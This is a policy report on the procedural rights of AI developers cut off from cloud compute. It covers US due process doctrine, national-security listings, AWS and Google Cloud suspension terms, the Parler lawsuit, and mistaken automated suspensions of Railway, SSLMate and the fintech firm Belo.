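# Due process for AI developers denied cloud computing on risk grounds

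## How a developer loses cloud access, and what a fair procedure requires

AI developers train and run their models on compute, which is processing power supplied mostly by specialized chips in data centers. Most developers rent it from compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and smaller firms that specialize in graphics processors. A provider can close a developer's account because it considers the developer a risk, and a government can place the developer on a restricted list. Sometimes the wrong company is affected because of a shared name, a faulty automated flag or an outdated ownership record. That company, known as a false positive, then has to find out what happened and get the decision reversed. Due process is the legal term for the procedure owed to those affected by such a decision, before or after it is made. It consists chiefly of notice, reasons and a chance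 to answer.

### What stops when access ends

Developers rent computing power mainly because of cost. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips, which have large upfront costs and benefit from economies of scale. Some leading AI companies run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the largest providers, but other developers depend on cloud accounts that the provider can shut off.

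When a developer loses cloud access, training stops. A training run adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, over days or months on many chips working together. Engineers save a copy of the weights at intervals, and a sudden cut-off loses any work done since the last copy. The developer's customers also lose service, through no fault of their own, because the model that answers their requests runs on rented chips too.

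The developer may also lose its files, including training data, code and saved weights. A suspension temporarily blocks the account and may leave the data intact. A termination permanently ends the account or contract, and if the provider then deletes the storage, a developer without a copy elsewhere has to start again. Even a developer with a copy must find enough available chips at another provider, which may refuse for the same reason as the first.

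### Three routes to denial

A developer loses cloud access most directly when the provider closes its account, either because the provider concludes that the developer has broken the terms of service or because it no longer wants the business. The Carnegie Endowment's policy brief *Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation* lists Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler in January 2021 as its recent example.

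A government designation, by contrast, legally restricts how others may deal with the developer. Exporters need a license to send specified US goods and technology to a party on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Placement on the Treasury's SDN List freezes a party's US property and bars US persons from dealing with it, so a US provider has no discretion to keep serving a listed customer.

The mixed case falls between these two. A government writes a general rule and a provider works out which customers the rule applies to, so no official ever names the developer. Heim and colleagues propose giving providers more of this work as "enforcers", who would restrict access for customers without a required license, refuse to deploy a non-compliant model, or disable a system that behaves dangerously. They compare this role to that of airlines that deny boarding and banks that block illicit money.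 Their scheme also builds on know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is.

Accountability is weakest on this mixed route because the provider can say the rule left it no choice, while the regulator can say the provider made the decision. If a provider faces a penalty for serving a prohibited customer but none for refusing a permitted one, it also has a reason to refuse more customers than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance.

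A customer often cannot tell which route led to the refusal. The Carnegie Endowment observed in a brief that a provider's decision not to host something may come from a government request, its own terms or general business interests, and that the public has little insight into how providers decide. It recommended a review process through which customers can challenge a provider's decision. The brief concerns content removal rather than AI training, but AI developers face the same lack of information. Without knowing who made the decision, a developer cannot tell whom to ask for reasons or which law applies.

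### Whom the due process clause binds

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person, including a corporation, of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This duty applies only to government. Justice Powell wrote in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that procedural due process "imposes constraints on governmental decisions". If a provider chooses on its own to close a developer's account, the developer has only the rights that its contract and ordinary commercial law provide.

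A private company can still become a "state actor", bound by the Constitution as a government agency would be, but the Supreme Court defined that category narrowly in a 2019 case about cable television. A New York City official had designated a private corporation, MNN, to run Manhattan's public access channels. Two people sued MNN, alleging that it had banned them from the channels for their views. The Court ruled for MNN by five votes to four, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2019). The Harvard Law Review's *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019) lists three ways a private body can become a state actor: the state compels the challenged action, entwines itself in the body's functions, or delegates a public function to it. A government license, contract or monopoly is not enough by itself, according to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), and neither is extensive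 regulation.

That was a free-speech case, but the same distinction between public and private action applies to due process. Renting out computers has never been an exclusive function of government, so a developer probably can't use the delegation argument. The compulsion argument is more promising when an official orders a provider to close a particular account. It is much weaker when the provider applies a general rule using its own judgment about the customer, as usually happens in the mixed route.

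### Foreign developers

A foreign developer may also have no right to due process. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in a case brought by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran that a foreign entity with neither property nor presence in the United States has no rights under the due process clause. A small amount of property may be enough. Two years later the court protected another Iranian group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, whose stake it later described in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) as a "small bank account".

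A developer abroad that rents chips in Singapore from a provider there may have nothing in the United States on which to base a due process claim. A developer with a prepaid contract with an American provider, or with its weights on a server in Virginia, has a better argument, since the D.C. Circuit in *Ralls* repeated an old Supreme Court statement that "valid contracts are property". But the D.C. Circuit also distinguished fully vested property from interests that someone can revoke at any time, and a cloud contract that lets the provider suspend a customer on suspicion looks like the revocable kind. None of these cases concerned rented compute, so the question is open.

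Besides being present in the country, the developer must have lost something that the law protects. Two rulings that the same judge issued four days apart in August 2026 show how fine the line between protected and unprotected losses can be. Both concerned the Pentagon's annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, and both companies argued that listing them without advance notice was unconstitutional. They relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to reputation counts only if something more comes with it, which can be the loss of a legal right or a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade.

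The drone maker DJI argued only that the stigma had shut it out of its trade. It had lost two major clients, and several states had barred their agencies from using its drones. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, held that these losses were not enough for a company that still led its market. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, relied instead on statutes that bar listed companies from certain federal contracts and grants. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that this automatic exclusion, together with the stigma, triggered the Due Process Clause, even though Hesai named no contract it meant to seek.

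Oddly, if providers drop an AI developer out of caution after a listing, the lost compute may not count as a constitutional injury, while a bar on government contracts that the developer never wanted might. The developer's claim is probably stronger if the list legally forbids providers to supply it. The nearest precedent that Garcia discusses is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted a notice in a town's liquor outlets forbidding sales of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that the notice changed her legal position and that she was owed a hearing before it was posted. A legal ban on selling compute to a named customer has much the same structure.

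### How much procedure: the Mathews test

Once the clause applies, a court has to decide how much procedure it demands. The usual test comes from *Mathews*, a case about disability insurance. Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports, wrote to him that it had tentatively found his disability at an end, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed the finding by letter, the agency held to it, and the government told him that payments would stop. Eldridge claimed a right to a full hearing before the cut-off. Powell told courts to weigh three factors:

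1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that more procedure would cost.

Eldridge lost his case. The disability program already gave recipients a summary of the evidence, access to their files and a chance to reply in writing before payments ended. They could have a full hearing afterwards, and anyone found to have been disabled all along would receive back payments.

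The first factor can weigh heavily when a developer loses compute. Back payment compensates reasonably well for a missed benefit check, though even there Powell accepted that Eldridge had a "colorable claim" to harm that later payments could not repair. A refund compensates much less well for having a product offline for two months.

The risk of error depends on what the decision-maker can see. According to Heim and colleagues, providers have billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware, which is probably enough to recognize a large training run and estimate its size. They cannot check details such as what data went into the training without direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider that flags a customer based on usage patterns therefore knows a good deal about the scale of the work but little about its purpose, so the customer's explanation could be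 very useful.

The government has an interest in acting quickly and secretly, because someone who learns that a cut-off is coming can copy the weights elsewhere or finish an attack. That argument is strong against a customer who appears to be running a cyberattack, but weak against a company accused of having unacceptable shareholders, since its ownership will be the same a week later.

### National security: Ralls v. CFIUS

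*Ralls* is the main authority against governments' usual argument that national security outweighs everything else in this balance. Ralls, a Delaware corporation with two Chinese owners, moved in March 2012 to acquire wind farm projects near a US naval installation (Jackson, *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, 2013). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, judged the purchase a threat and halted construction at the sites. The President then prohibited the deal and ordered Ralls to divest (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014).

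Ralls had not gone unheard. It had submitted written arguments, given officials a presentation and answered their questions, and the trial court thought this sufficient. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because nobody had shown Ralls the evidence and so it could neither address the government's actual concerns nor correct its facts. The court held that the government must, at the least:

- inform the affected party of the official action;
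- give it access to the unclassified evidence behind that action;
- let it rebut that evidence before the prohibition takes effect.

The interests at stake were worth $6 million, a modest sum beside the cost of a large AI training run.

The ruling lets the government keep classified evidence secret, and courts still cannot review the President's judgment that a deal threatens security. A developer could therefore receive everything *Ralls* requires and still lose, or receive a file with the important pages blacked out. The Pentagon gave DJI a report with two main findings but blacked out the entire explanation for one of them.

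Officials may also postpone notice, but they need a reason specific to the case. In Hesai's appeal, the Pentagon warned that companies with advance notice might spin off assets or conceal who owned them. Garcia found no explanation of why a publicly traded company that was already on the list would do so. He contrasted this with a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning, partly because someone who was warned could have moved, hidden or destroyed it. Model weights are easier to move than a yacht, so a government might well meet this standard if it had evidence that a particular developer would export them, but not if it had only a general worry about AI.

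Winning on procedure can also change little in the short run. The Pentagon relisted Hesai in October 2024, and in August 2026 the court ruled the relisting unlawful because the Pentagon had not given Hesai the required notice and chance to reply. The court left the listing in force while the Pentagon provided them.

### Seven questions for every case

These decisions suggest questions to ask about any loss of compute, whether a government or a private provider is responsible, although only the government has a constitutional duty to give satisfactory answers.

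1. Who decided? The provider, a government, or a provider applying a government rule: the answer determines which law the customer can use.
2. With what notice? Even a day's warning may be enough to save a training run and copy the weights.
3. On what stated reasons? "Violation of our terms" gives a customer nothing to rebut. A named transaction or shareholder does.
4. Who reviewed the decision? A second look by the team that made the mistake is worth less than one by somebody independent of it.
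5. How long did correction take? A small developer may run out of money before a court rules in its favor.
6. What access continued meanwhile? This covers interim relief, meaning full or partial access during the dispute, down to permission to download stored files.
7. What compensation followed? Eldridge could have recovered his missed payments. What Ralls and Hesai won from the appeals court was more procedure.

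## Termination under contract: Parler against Amazon Web Services

In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped hosting Parler, a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter. Parler asked a federal judge to order AWS to restore service. Parler did not train AI models, but it rented servers under AWS's standard agreement, and its lawsuit tested how far that agreement protects a customer the provider considers dangerous.

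### What the standard terms allow

The agreement has since changed. Under the version AWS (2026) published on June 1, 2026, it may suspend an account "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The word "could" sets a low bar for the last two grounds. AWS may also suspend an account for a material breach of the agreement, unpaid bills or insolvency. Customers are responsible for what their users do, so a developer that offers a chatbot to the public may be in breach because one user got it to help with a fraud.

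The agreement describes suspension as temporary. AWS can also end the contract altogether, with very different consequences for the customer depending on how it does so:

| AWS's step | Grounds | Advance notice | Time to fix the problem | Time to retrieve data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Risk, material breach, non-payment or insolvency | None | None | No provision |
| Termination for convenience | Any reason | 30 days | Not applicable | 30 days, if the customer has paid its bills |
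| Termination for breach | Material breach | 30 days | 30 days | None promised |
| Immediate termination | A ground for suspension that the customer cannot remedy, or has not remedied within 30 days of suspension; the law or a government request; changes in a technology partnership | None | None, or the 30 days since suspension | None promised |

AWS therefore gives a customer about 60 days to leave with its files if it no longer wants the customer's business, but it may give no time at all if it accuses the customer of something dangerous, even mistakenly. By comparison, AWS normally promises at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important feature that a customer uses.

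The contract lets AWS terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an official who wants an account closed may not need a legal order. Customers also promise that neither they nor their owners are on any government's list of restricted parties, including the Entity List. A listing can therefore put a developer in breach of its cloud contract even if the listing itself does not forbid cloud services.

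The agreement requires AWS to notify a suspended customer, but not to give reasons or offer an internal appeal. An email counts as notice from the moment AWS sends it, even if nobody receives it. A customer in the United States who wants outside review of the decision has to go to binding arbitration. The arbitrator can order AWS to restore service, but courts have little power to review the arbitrator's decision.

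Compensation is also limited. The agreement excludes lost profits, the value of the customer's content and losses from the service being unavailable. It caps any other damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. A startup that paid AWS $2 million in a year and lost a $20 million contract because of a wrongful suspension could recover $2 million at most, and probably much less because its main loss is excluded. For customers in the European Union, neither the exclusions nor the cap applies if AWS acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. AWS may choose not to bill for the period after a suspension unless it reinstates the account, so a customer who gets the decision reversed can receive a bill for the outage.

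Google Cloud's terms appear to be similar. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes terms of service, Google can suspend a customer immediately upon notice on any of four grounds, without a prior hearing. ConductAtlas (2026) reported that changes dated September 3, 2026 also let Google terminate immediately for a breach that the customer cannot cure, and suspend customers who pay by methods such as bank transfer if it reasonably sees a risk of non-payment. Google's acceptable use policy for cloud customers, last modified in October 2025, forbids violating other people's legal rights and promoting illegal activity, among other things, and a violation may lead to suspension, termination or both (Google, 2025).

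When Google suspends a project, running workloads shut down and the owners get an email, according to Google's *Project suspension guidelines*. For accounts bought through a reseller, Google states that the email explains why it suspended the account. This helps, but a description of practice is weaker than a contractual promise. ConductAtlas advises customers with a negotiated enterprise agreement to check whether it gives them more notice or time to cure a breach. Presumably, large developers can bargain for such terms, while small ones have to accept the standard form.

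### The warnings and the shutdown

The two companies gave the court different accounts of the weeks before Parler went offline. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in its *Opposition to Parler LLC's Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021) that it first warned Parler on November 17, 2020, when it sent Parler two posts and asked whether they violated Parler's own policies. Parler replied two days later that it had referred one of them for investigation. Over the next seven weeks, AWS reported more than 100 further posts, including calls to assassinate politicians and shoot police officers. AWS complained that Parler removed such posts late or only after several reminders.

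Parler (2021) replied that it had promptly investigated and removed what AWS flagged, and that AWS had never told it of a breach before January 9. AWS had flagged no specific posts between December 19 and January 8. In early January, AWS forwarded a general complaint and then told Parler to consider the matter "resolved". In *Declaration of Amy Peikoff*, Parler's chief policy officer (Peikoff, 2021) described reviewing flagged posts personally or sending them to a "Community Jury".

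AWS was also still trying to sell Parler more services. Matze (2021), who then ran Parler, recalled in *Declaration of John Matze Jr* that the two companies met on November 10 and discussed moving the network to Amazon's proprietary database. This was one week before the date AWS gave for its first warning.

Much of what both companies said can be true. AWS often complained about individual posts, and Parler removed many of them. But until the last two days, AWS apparently did not warn that Parler's whole moderation system, which relied on reports made after posts appeared, put the account at risk. A customer that receives routine abuse reports along with sales offers could easily miss the danger.

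Supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Twitter banned Trump two days later. New users then poured into Parler, which built up a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On the evening of January 9, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, about 30 hours later. AWS cited 98 posts it had reported and a steady rise in violent content, and explained why it thought Parler's plan to use volunteer moderators would fail. It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere.

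Parler got more notice and fuller reasons than today's AWS agreement would guarantee, but it got no review. According to Parler, AWS officials told it by phone that it could do nothing to get the service back.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Parler sued on the morning of January 11, 2021, after AWS had cut it off overnight. It wanted an emergency order before AWS had been heard, but Judge Barbara Rothstein required it to notify AWS and held a hearing by video on January 14. On January 21, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington denied Parler a preliminary injunction, which would have restored service until trial (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). To get the injunction, Parler generally had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favored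 it.

Parler's contract claim relied on a clause that let either side terminate for a material breach only if the other failed to fix the breach within 30 days of notice. Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend a customer. A breach by the customer gave AWS that right. AWS maintained that it had only suspended the account. Parler argued that this was actually a termination, since it makes no sense to move a customer's data elsewhere for a temporary suspension. Rothstein thought the difference did not matter because the agreement allowed both on the same grounds. Parler's claim that it was owed 30 days failed because it had not denied that some posts on its network violated AWS's policies.

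Parler also alleged that AWS had acted to protect Twitter, a larger customer, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The section Parler relied on forbids agreements that restrain trade, so Parler needed evidence of such an agreement between AWS and Twitter. It had no such evidence, and an AWS executive swore that, to the executive's knowledge, the companies had never discussed Parler. AWS also could not have treated Parler and Twitter alike, because it did not yet host Twitter's main feed.

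The third claim was that AWS had unlawfully interfered with Parler's business relationships. Washington law requires an improper purpose or improper means for such a claim, and exercising a contractual right in good faith is neither. This claim was therefore weak once Rothstein had found that AWS probably had the right to cut Parler off.

Parler's best argument was that it might go out of business, and Rothstein accepted that such an injury may be irreparable. But she made no finding that it was likely, and she noted Parler's admission that money could compensate for much of the damage. An AI developer that made the same admission could lose an injunction because damages would be an adequate remedy, and then find that AWS's current agreement excludes most of those damages.

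The case tested whether the contract permitted AWS to act immediately, not whether AWS was right about how dangerous Parler was. Rothstein considered the danger when she weighed the hardships and the public interest, and she was convinced that restoring service would lead to more violent posts. But she did not decide whether Parler was worse than other social networks or whether its promised improvements would have worked, so the ruling is of limited use against a developer that denies any breach. If AWS wrongly accused a company of training a model for cyberattacks, the company could argue that AWS had not "reasonably" determined anything.

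Under its current terms, AWS may suspend a customer for a material breach, but may then terminate immediately only if the customer cannot fix the problem or fails to do so within 30 days. The distinction that Rothstein thought immaterial would therefore matter. Parler could have pointed out that, by its own count, it had cut the backlog from 26,000 posts to about 1,000 within 48 hours, though its network would still have been offline while it argued this.

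### The later lawsuits

Parler dropped the federal case on March 2, 2021 with a *Plaintiff's Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Without Prejudice*, which left it free to sue again, and sued in a Washington state court the same day. Parler's *Complaint* (2021) left out the federal antitrust claim and made 15 claims under state and local law, including breach of contract, defamation and unfair business practices. It called AWS's agreement a "contract of adhesion", a standard form that the customer must accept without negotiation, and objected that AWS could rewrite it at any time by posting a new version online.

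One of its arguments also applies to AI. No social network can stop all its users from posting forbidden content, so a contract that treats each such post as a breach by the customer puts the whole industry permanently in breach and lets the provider choose whom to cut off. The developer of a public chatbot has much the same problem, since no safeguard stops every user who tries to misuse the model.

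No court had reached that argument by autumn 2021. Amazon moved the case to federal court on March 3, minutes before Parler served it with the complaint. The two sides disputed for almost seven months whether the case belonged there, which depended on the citizenship of a family trust that partly owned Parler. On September 30, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington sent the case back to state court in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021). By then, nearly nine months after the shutdown, no judge had made a final ruling on whether AWS had broken its contract.

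### How much discretion providers should have

Providers have good reasons to want the power that AWS used, most obviously speed. If a customer's machines are attacking a hospital, nobody would want the provider to wait 30 days for the customer to cure its breach. But the need for speed only justifies cutting the customer off first, not refusing to review the decision after the attack has stopped and the customer has offered an explanation. Providers can also give reasons quickly, as AWS did when it wrote Parler a fairly detailed explanation in the middle of a national crisis.

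Providers also worry about liability for what their customers do. AWS's agreement shifts much of this risk to customers by requiring them to cover its losses from third-party claims over their use of the service, though the promise is worth little if the customer is bankrupt. In the Parler case, AWS also invoked Section 230, a US statute that limits the liability of online services for content that others create. It is much less clear that the statute would protect a company renting out chips on which a model generates something harmful. The liability argument is strongest where the law penalizes the provider itself for serving a customer, as sanctions law does. Even then, a provider that has flagged the wrong company gains no legal protection from refusing to correct the error.

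The remaining argument is freedom of contract. A business can ordinarily choose its customers, and a customer that dislikes AWS's terms can go elsewhere. Parler responded that AWS held nearly a third of the world cloud market, which is a weak answer because two thirds of the market was still open to it. The refusals it met there are better evidence that it could not easily go elsewhere. At least six other large providers reportedly turned Parler down before a smaller host, SkySilk, took it on in mid-February, according to PYMNTS's *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon*. Parler blamed AWS's public accusations, but the other providers may have reached the same conclusion from the same posts. Either way, Parler had little choice in a market with many sellers, and a developer with a reputation for dangerous AI could face the same problem.

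Moving to another provider is difficult even when one agrees to take the customer. On the evening of AWS's email, Matze predicted less than 12 hours of downtime, saying Parler had avoided Amazon's proprietary technology. Parler was offline for more than a month. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler* reported Matze's later explanation that the site had depended heavily on Amazon engineering and that Amazon's action had deterred other vendors. An AI developer can become similarly dependent, for instance by writing its training software for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

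In the 30 hours that Parler had, a large AI developer could save about 135 terabytes if it could copy data out at 10 gigabits per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and could be copied in under half an hour. A petabyte of training data would take more than nine days, so most of it would still be on AWS's servers when access ended. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data, but its current agreement contains no such promise to a customer it terminates for cause.

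## Automated suspension by mistake: Railway and SSLMate on Google Cloud

AWS employees had been writing to Parler for weeks before AWS suspended it. Providers also suspend accounts automatically when software flags activity that looks like fraud or abuse, so a mistake can take a customer offline before any employee has looked at the case. Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a hosting company, this way in May 2026. It had already suspended a smaller customer, SSLMate, three times without telling its founder why. Neither company trains AI models, but a developer renting AI chips from Google depends on the same suspension and appeal procedure.

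### Railway's eight-hour outage

Railway hosts other companies' software, both on its own machines and on ones it rents from Google and Amazon. It has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). The Stack (2026) reported that Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud.

Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, gave Railway's account of what happened on May 19. Google "incorrectly" suspended Railway's main account as part of an automated action that affected many accounts, and contacted none of those customers beforehand. Their timeline runs as follows:

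| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Railway finds that Google has suspended its account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and reaches its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off and the disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Software that Railway runs outside Google starts to become unreachable |
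| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
| 01:30 | Machines begin to recover |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its dashboard and logins work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |

Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, but that is a minute after Railway discovered it and ten minutes after the first failures. It probably took effect by 22:10, so Google locked the account for about 19 minutes rather than nine. Either way, the lockout was a small part of an outage that lasted about eight hours.

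Most of the outage came after Google reversed its decision, because restoring the account did not restart what the suspension had stopped. Railway had to get its disks, machines and network back separately. The disks were ready by 23:54, but Railway then had to wait more than an hour and a half for Google's network. When Railway published its report, it was still asking Google whether that delay was Google's fault.

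Railway's own design spread the outage beyond Google. Its machines elsewhere kept running, but the system that directs visitors to the right machine relied on a directory hosted at Google. As Railway's servers' temporary copies of that directory expired, software on Amazon's machines and Railway's own became unreachable too. Later, so many of Railway's systems tried to reconnect at once that GitHub, the code-hosting site, limited their requests, which blocked some users from logging in. Railway took full responsibility for depending so heavily on one provider, and it plans to use Google only as a backup.

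### The missing explanation

Google appears to have published no explanation for the suspension by early December 2026. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) found none in the days after the outage. In June, TechRadar reported, without naming its source, that Google had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. That conflicts with Railway's statement that no customer heard from Google before the suspensions. Google may have warned the users whose accounts it had identified as abusive and then suspended other accounts along with them, but this is a guess.

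Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, suggested that the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule (Sharwood, 2026, *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*). This is plausible because Railway runs its users' code under its own account, so if a few users mined cryptocurrency, Railway might look like the miner. AI developers could face a similar problem, since training a model, like mining, keeps processors busy for days.

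Google has explained a serious error before. In 2024 it deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and later disclosed that its staff had left a setting blank, which gave the service an automatic end date. Google has a better excuse for silence about Railway, because publishing the details of an abuse detector would help abusers avoid it. But it could still tell a cleared customer privately what went wrong. Railway's report said that Google's internal review was still under way, so Google may have told Railway since then.

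### SSLMate's three suspensions

SSLMate helps customers manage the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. It uses Google Cloud mainly to connect to its customers' Google accounts. Its founder, Andrew Ayer, described the suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025) on agwa.name.

The first suspension came in 2024. Google sent no notice, and Ayer didn't learn of it right away because the resulting errors appeared only on customers' screens. Google's support staff answered fairly quickly, but they required Ayer to write from the email address on the account, which Google had disabled, so the message bounced. When Ayer wrote from another address, they at first refused to discuss the case. They also asked for the IDs of SSLMate's projects, the units into which Google Cloud divides a customer's work. Ayer could look these up only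 in the console, the control panel Google had locked SSLMate out of.

After several emails and a phone verification, Ayer got back into the console and found two projects still suspended. The next day, Google sent an automated email saying it had restricted SSLMate's access again. Twelve hours later, Google's compliance team reinstated the projects, but Ayer could not open the console for another seven hours.

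The second suspension, on October 24, 2025, was much shorter. Ayer had set up an automatic check after the first one, and it detected the problem. Ayer could still log in, and Google soon sent emails saying it had reinstated the projects "based on information" that Ayer had supposedly provided. Google had sent no email announcing the suspension.

A week later it happened again. This time, the console displayed a notice of a terms of service violation and an appeal form, which Ayer filled in that Friday. On Sunday, Google announced in an automated email that it had now suspended SSLMate completely. Ayer published the post on Monday. Shortly after it reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, Google reinstated most of the projects, and it restored full access within hours.

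Google never explained any of the three suspensions or told Ayer how to prevent another. Its system also blocked connections inconsistently. One customer's connection kept working throughout all three suspensions, although it ran through the same suspended project as the others.

This is only Ayer's side, and SSLMate may have done something that looked suspicious. But as far as Ayer reported, Google reinstated the company each time without asking it to change anything, which suggests that Google found no real violation.

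### Google's published procedure

Google's written procedure is considerably better than the treatment either company received, because it normally starts with a warning. According to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, algorithms look for projects that seem malicious or break the rules, and the compliance team emails the project's owner with the reason and a way to fix the problem. The owner has a limited time to fix it and respond. Google may suspend a project without warning if the violation creates an emergency security issue. Railway and SSLMate received no warning, and Google has not said publicly whether it considered either case an emergency.

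If Google suspends the project, the owner should receive a second email with instructions for an appeal. Google can also suspend the customer's access to all of Google Cloud, their billing account, or their entire Google account, including Gmail. In the last case, it sends the notice to a backup email address or phone number if Google has one. During the 2024 suspension, Ayer apparently had to get access restored at three of these levels in turn, with separate messages for each.

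To appeal, the owner has to sign in, open the appeals page, and explain what the project does and what has changed. A customer who did nothing wrong can offer a "business justification" instead. The FAQ describes mistaken suspensions as "extremely rare". Signing in is easy if Google has suspended only one project but may be impossible if it has disabled the owner's whole account. Google Cloud's suspension guidelines tell owners in that situation to contact support by logging in to their Google account. The notice should contain a link that avoids this problem, but Ayer never received one. Google recommends giving every project more than one owner, which protects against losing a single login but not against the project itself being suspended.

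An employee then reviews the appeal and replies "in most cases" within two business days. Google formally met this target for SSLMate's third suspension, since Ayer appealed on a Friday and regained access on Monday. Another customer, Khaled_m (2025), complained on a Google forum in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project* that he or she had waited more than eight days without a reply. A Google community manager answered that such appeals frequently take longer than two days and, going by other customers' reports, can take two to four weeks. The manager also advised against sending repeated appeals because they could push the case back in the queue.

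Similar complaints continued in 2026. In April, *Suspended Google Cloud Project* (fernandoredondo, 2026) reported that about 1,200 paying users of a study app could not log in, and that Google had not answered an appeal after nine days. *Default Gemini Project suspended* (2026) describes a customer who received an acknowledgment on June 2 promising a decision within two business days, and was still waiting three weeks later. *Requesting Help* says that the appeal form allowed only 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, which is very little room to explain a technical problem.

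These posts don't show how long a typical appeal takes, because customers who get a quick answer have no reason to complain on a forum. Some of the suspensions were justified, at least at first. The owner of the study app, for example, had exposed login credentials. But customers who have fixed a real problem need an answer as urgently as those suspended by mistake.

A suspended customer also can't retrieve its files and, according to the FAQ, has to appeal and wait. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and finishes deleting it about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner. An AI developer whose only copy of a model's weights is in the project therefore has months to win an appeal before it loses them, but it can't use them elsewhere in the meantime.

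Google had promised in 2018 to rely less on automatic suspensions. A customer that monitored wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries had complained that Google shut down its systems without warning and threatened to delete the project within three business days, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*. Google apologized and announced new rules for suspected fraud, which The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) described:

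- Established customers who pay offline would no longer face automatic suspension.
- Established customers who pay online would get notice and five days to fix the problem.
- For everyone else, a second person would review the case before any suspension.

Google also said the three-day deadline in its emails was a typo for 30 days. These promises covered fraud but not every kind of abuse, so whether Google broke them when it suspended Railway depends on its reason, which is unpublished. The current FAQ and guidelines mention human review only after a customer appeals.

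### Anthropic's mistaken block of Belo

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic wrongly blocked an entire company, the Argentine financial technology firm Belo, from using its Claude models. Belo lost more than 60 accounts. Its own servers were unaffected because it had lost access to a model, not to rented compute, but its employees reportedly relied on Claude for their daily work, including saved conversations and connections to other software.

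Anthropic's email cited its usage policy but did not specify which rule Belo had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Belo could appeal only through an online form. Pato Molina, its chief technology officer, complained on X, and Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported. Belo was told that the block had been a false positive. That is more than Google told SSLMate, but it doesn't explain what triggered the block or whether it could happen again.

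Unlike Google, Anthropic publishes some enforcement figures. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 30 appeals. The number of wrongful bans could be higher, since some users never appeal and reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

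Anthropic also does better than Google on access to data, at least for individuals. According to Anthropic's help pages, users on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans who are banned for violating the usage policy can still log in and export their data. Google could similarly let suspended customers download files without running anything, though it would need an exception for stolen or illegal material.

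### What an account manager is worth

Railway reached its account manager at 22:22 and had its account back seven minutes later. SSLMate waited about three days during its third suspension, and several customers on Google's forums waited for weeks.

The account manager may not be the only reason Google restored Railway's account. Google had suspended many accounts at once and might already have been reversing all the suspensions. It is not known how long the other customers waited, so Railway's wait can't be compared with theirs. Railway's statements about Google's response also differ. Saraceno told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage, and Railway's status page recorded an escalation to Google at 22:43, after the account was back. Perhaps the account manager got the suspension lifted quickly, but the engineers who were needed to repair the disks and network arrived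 later.

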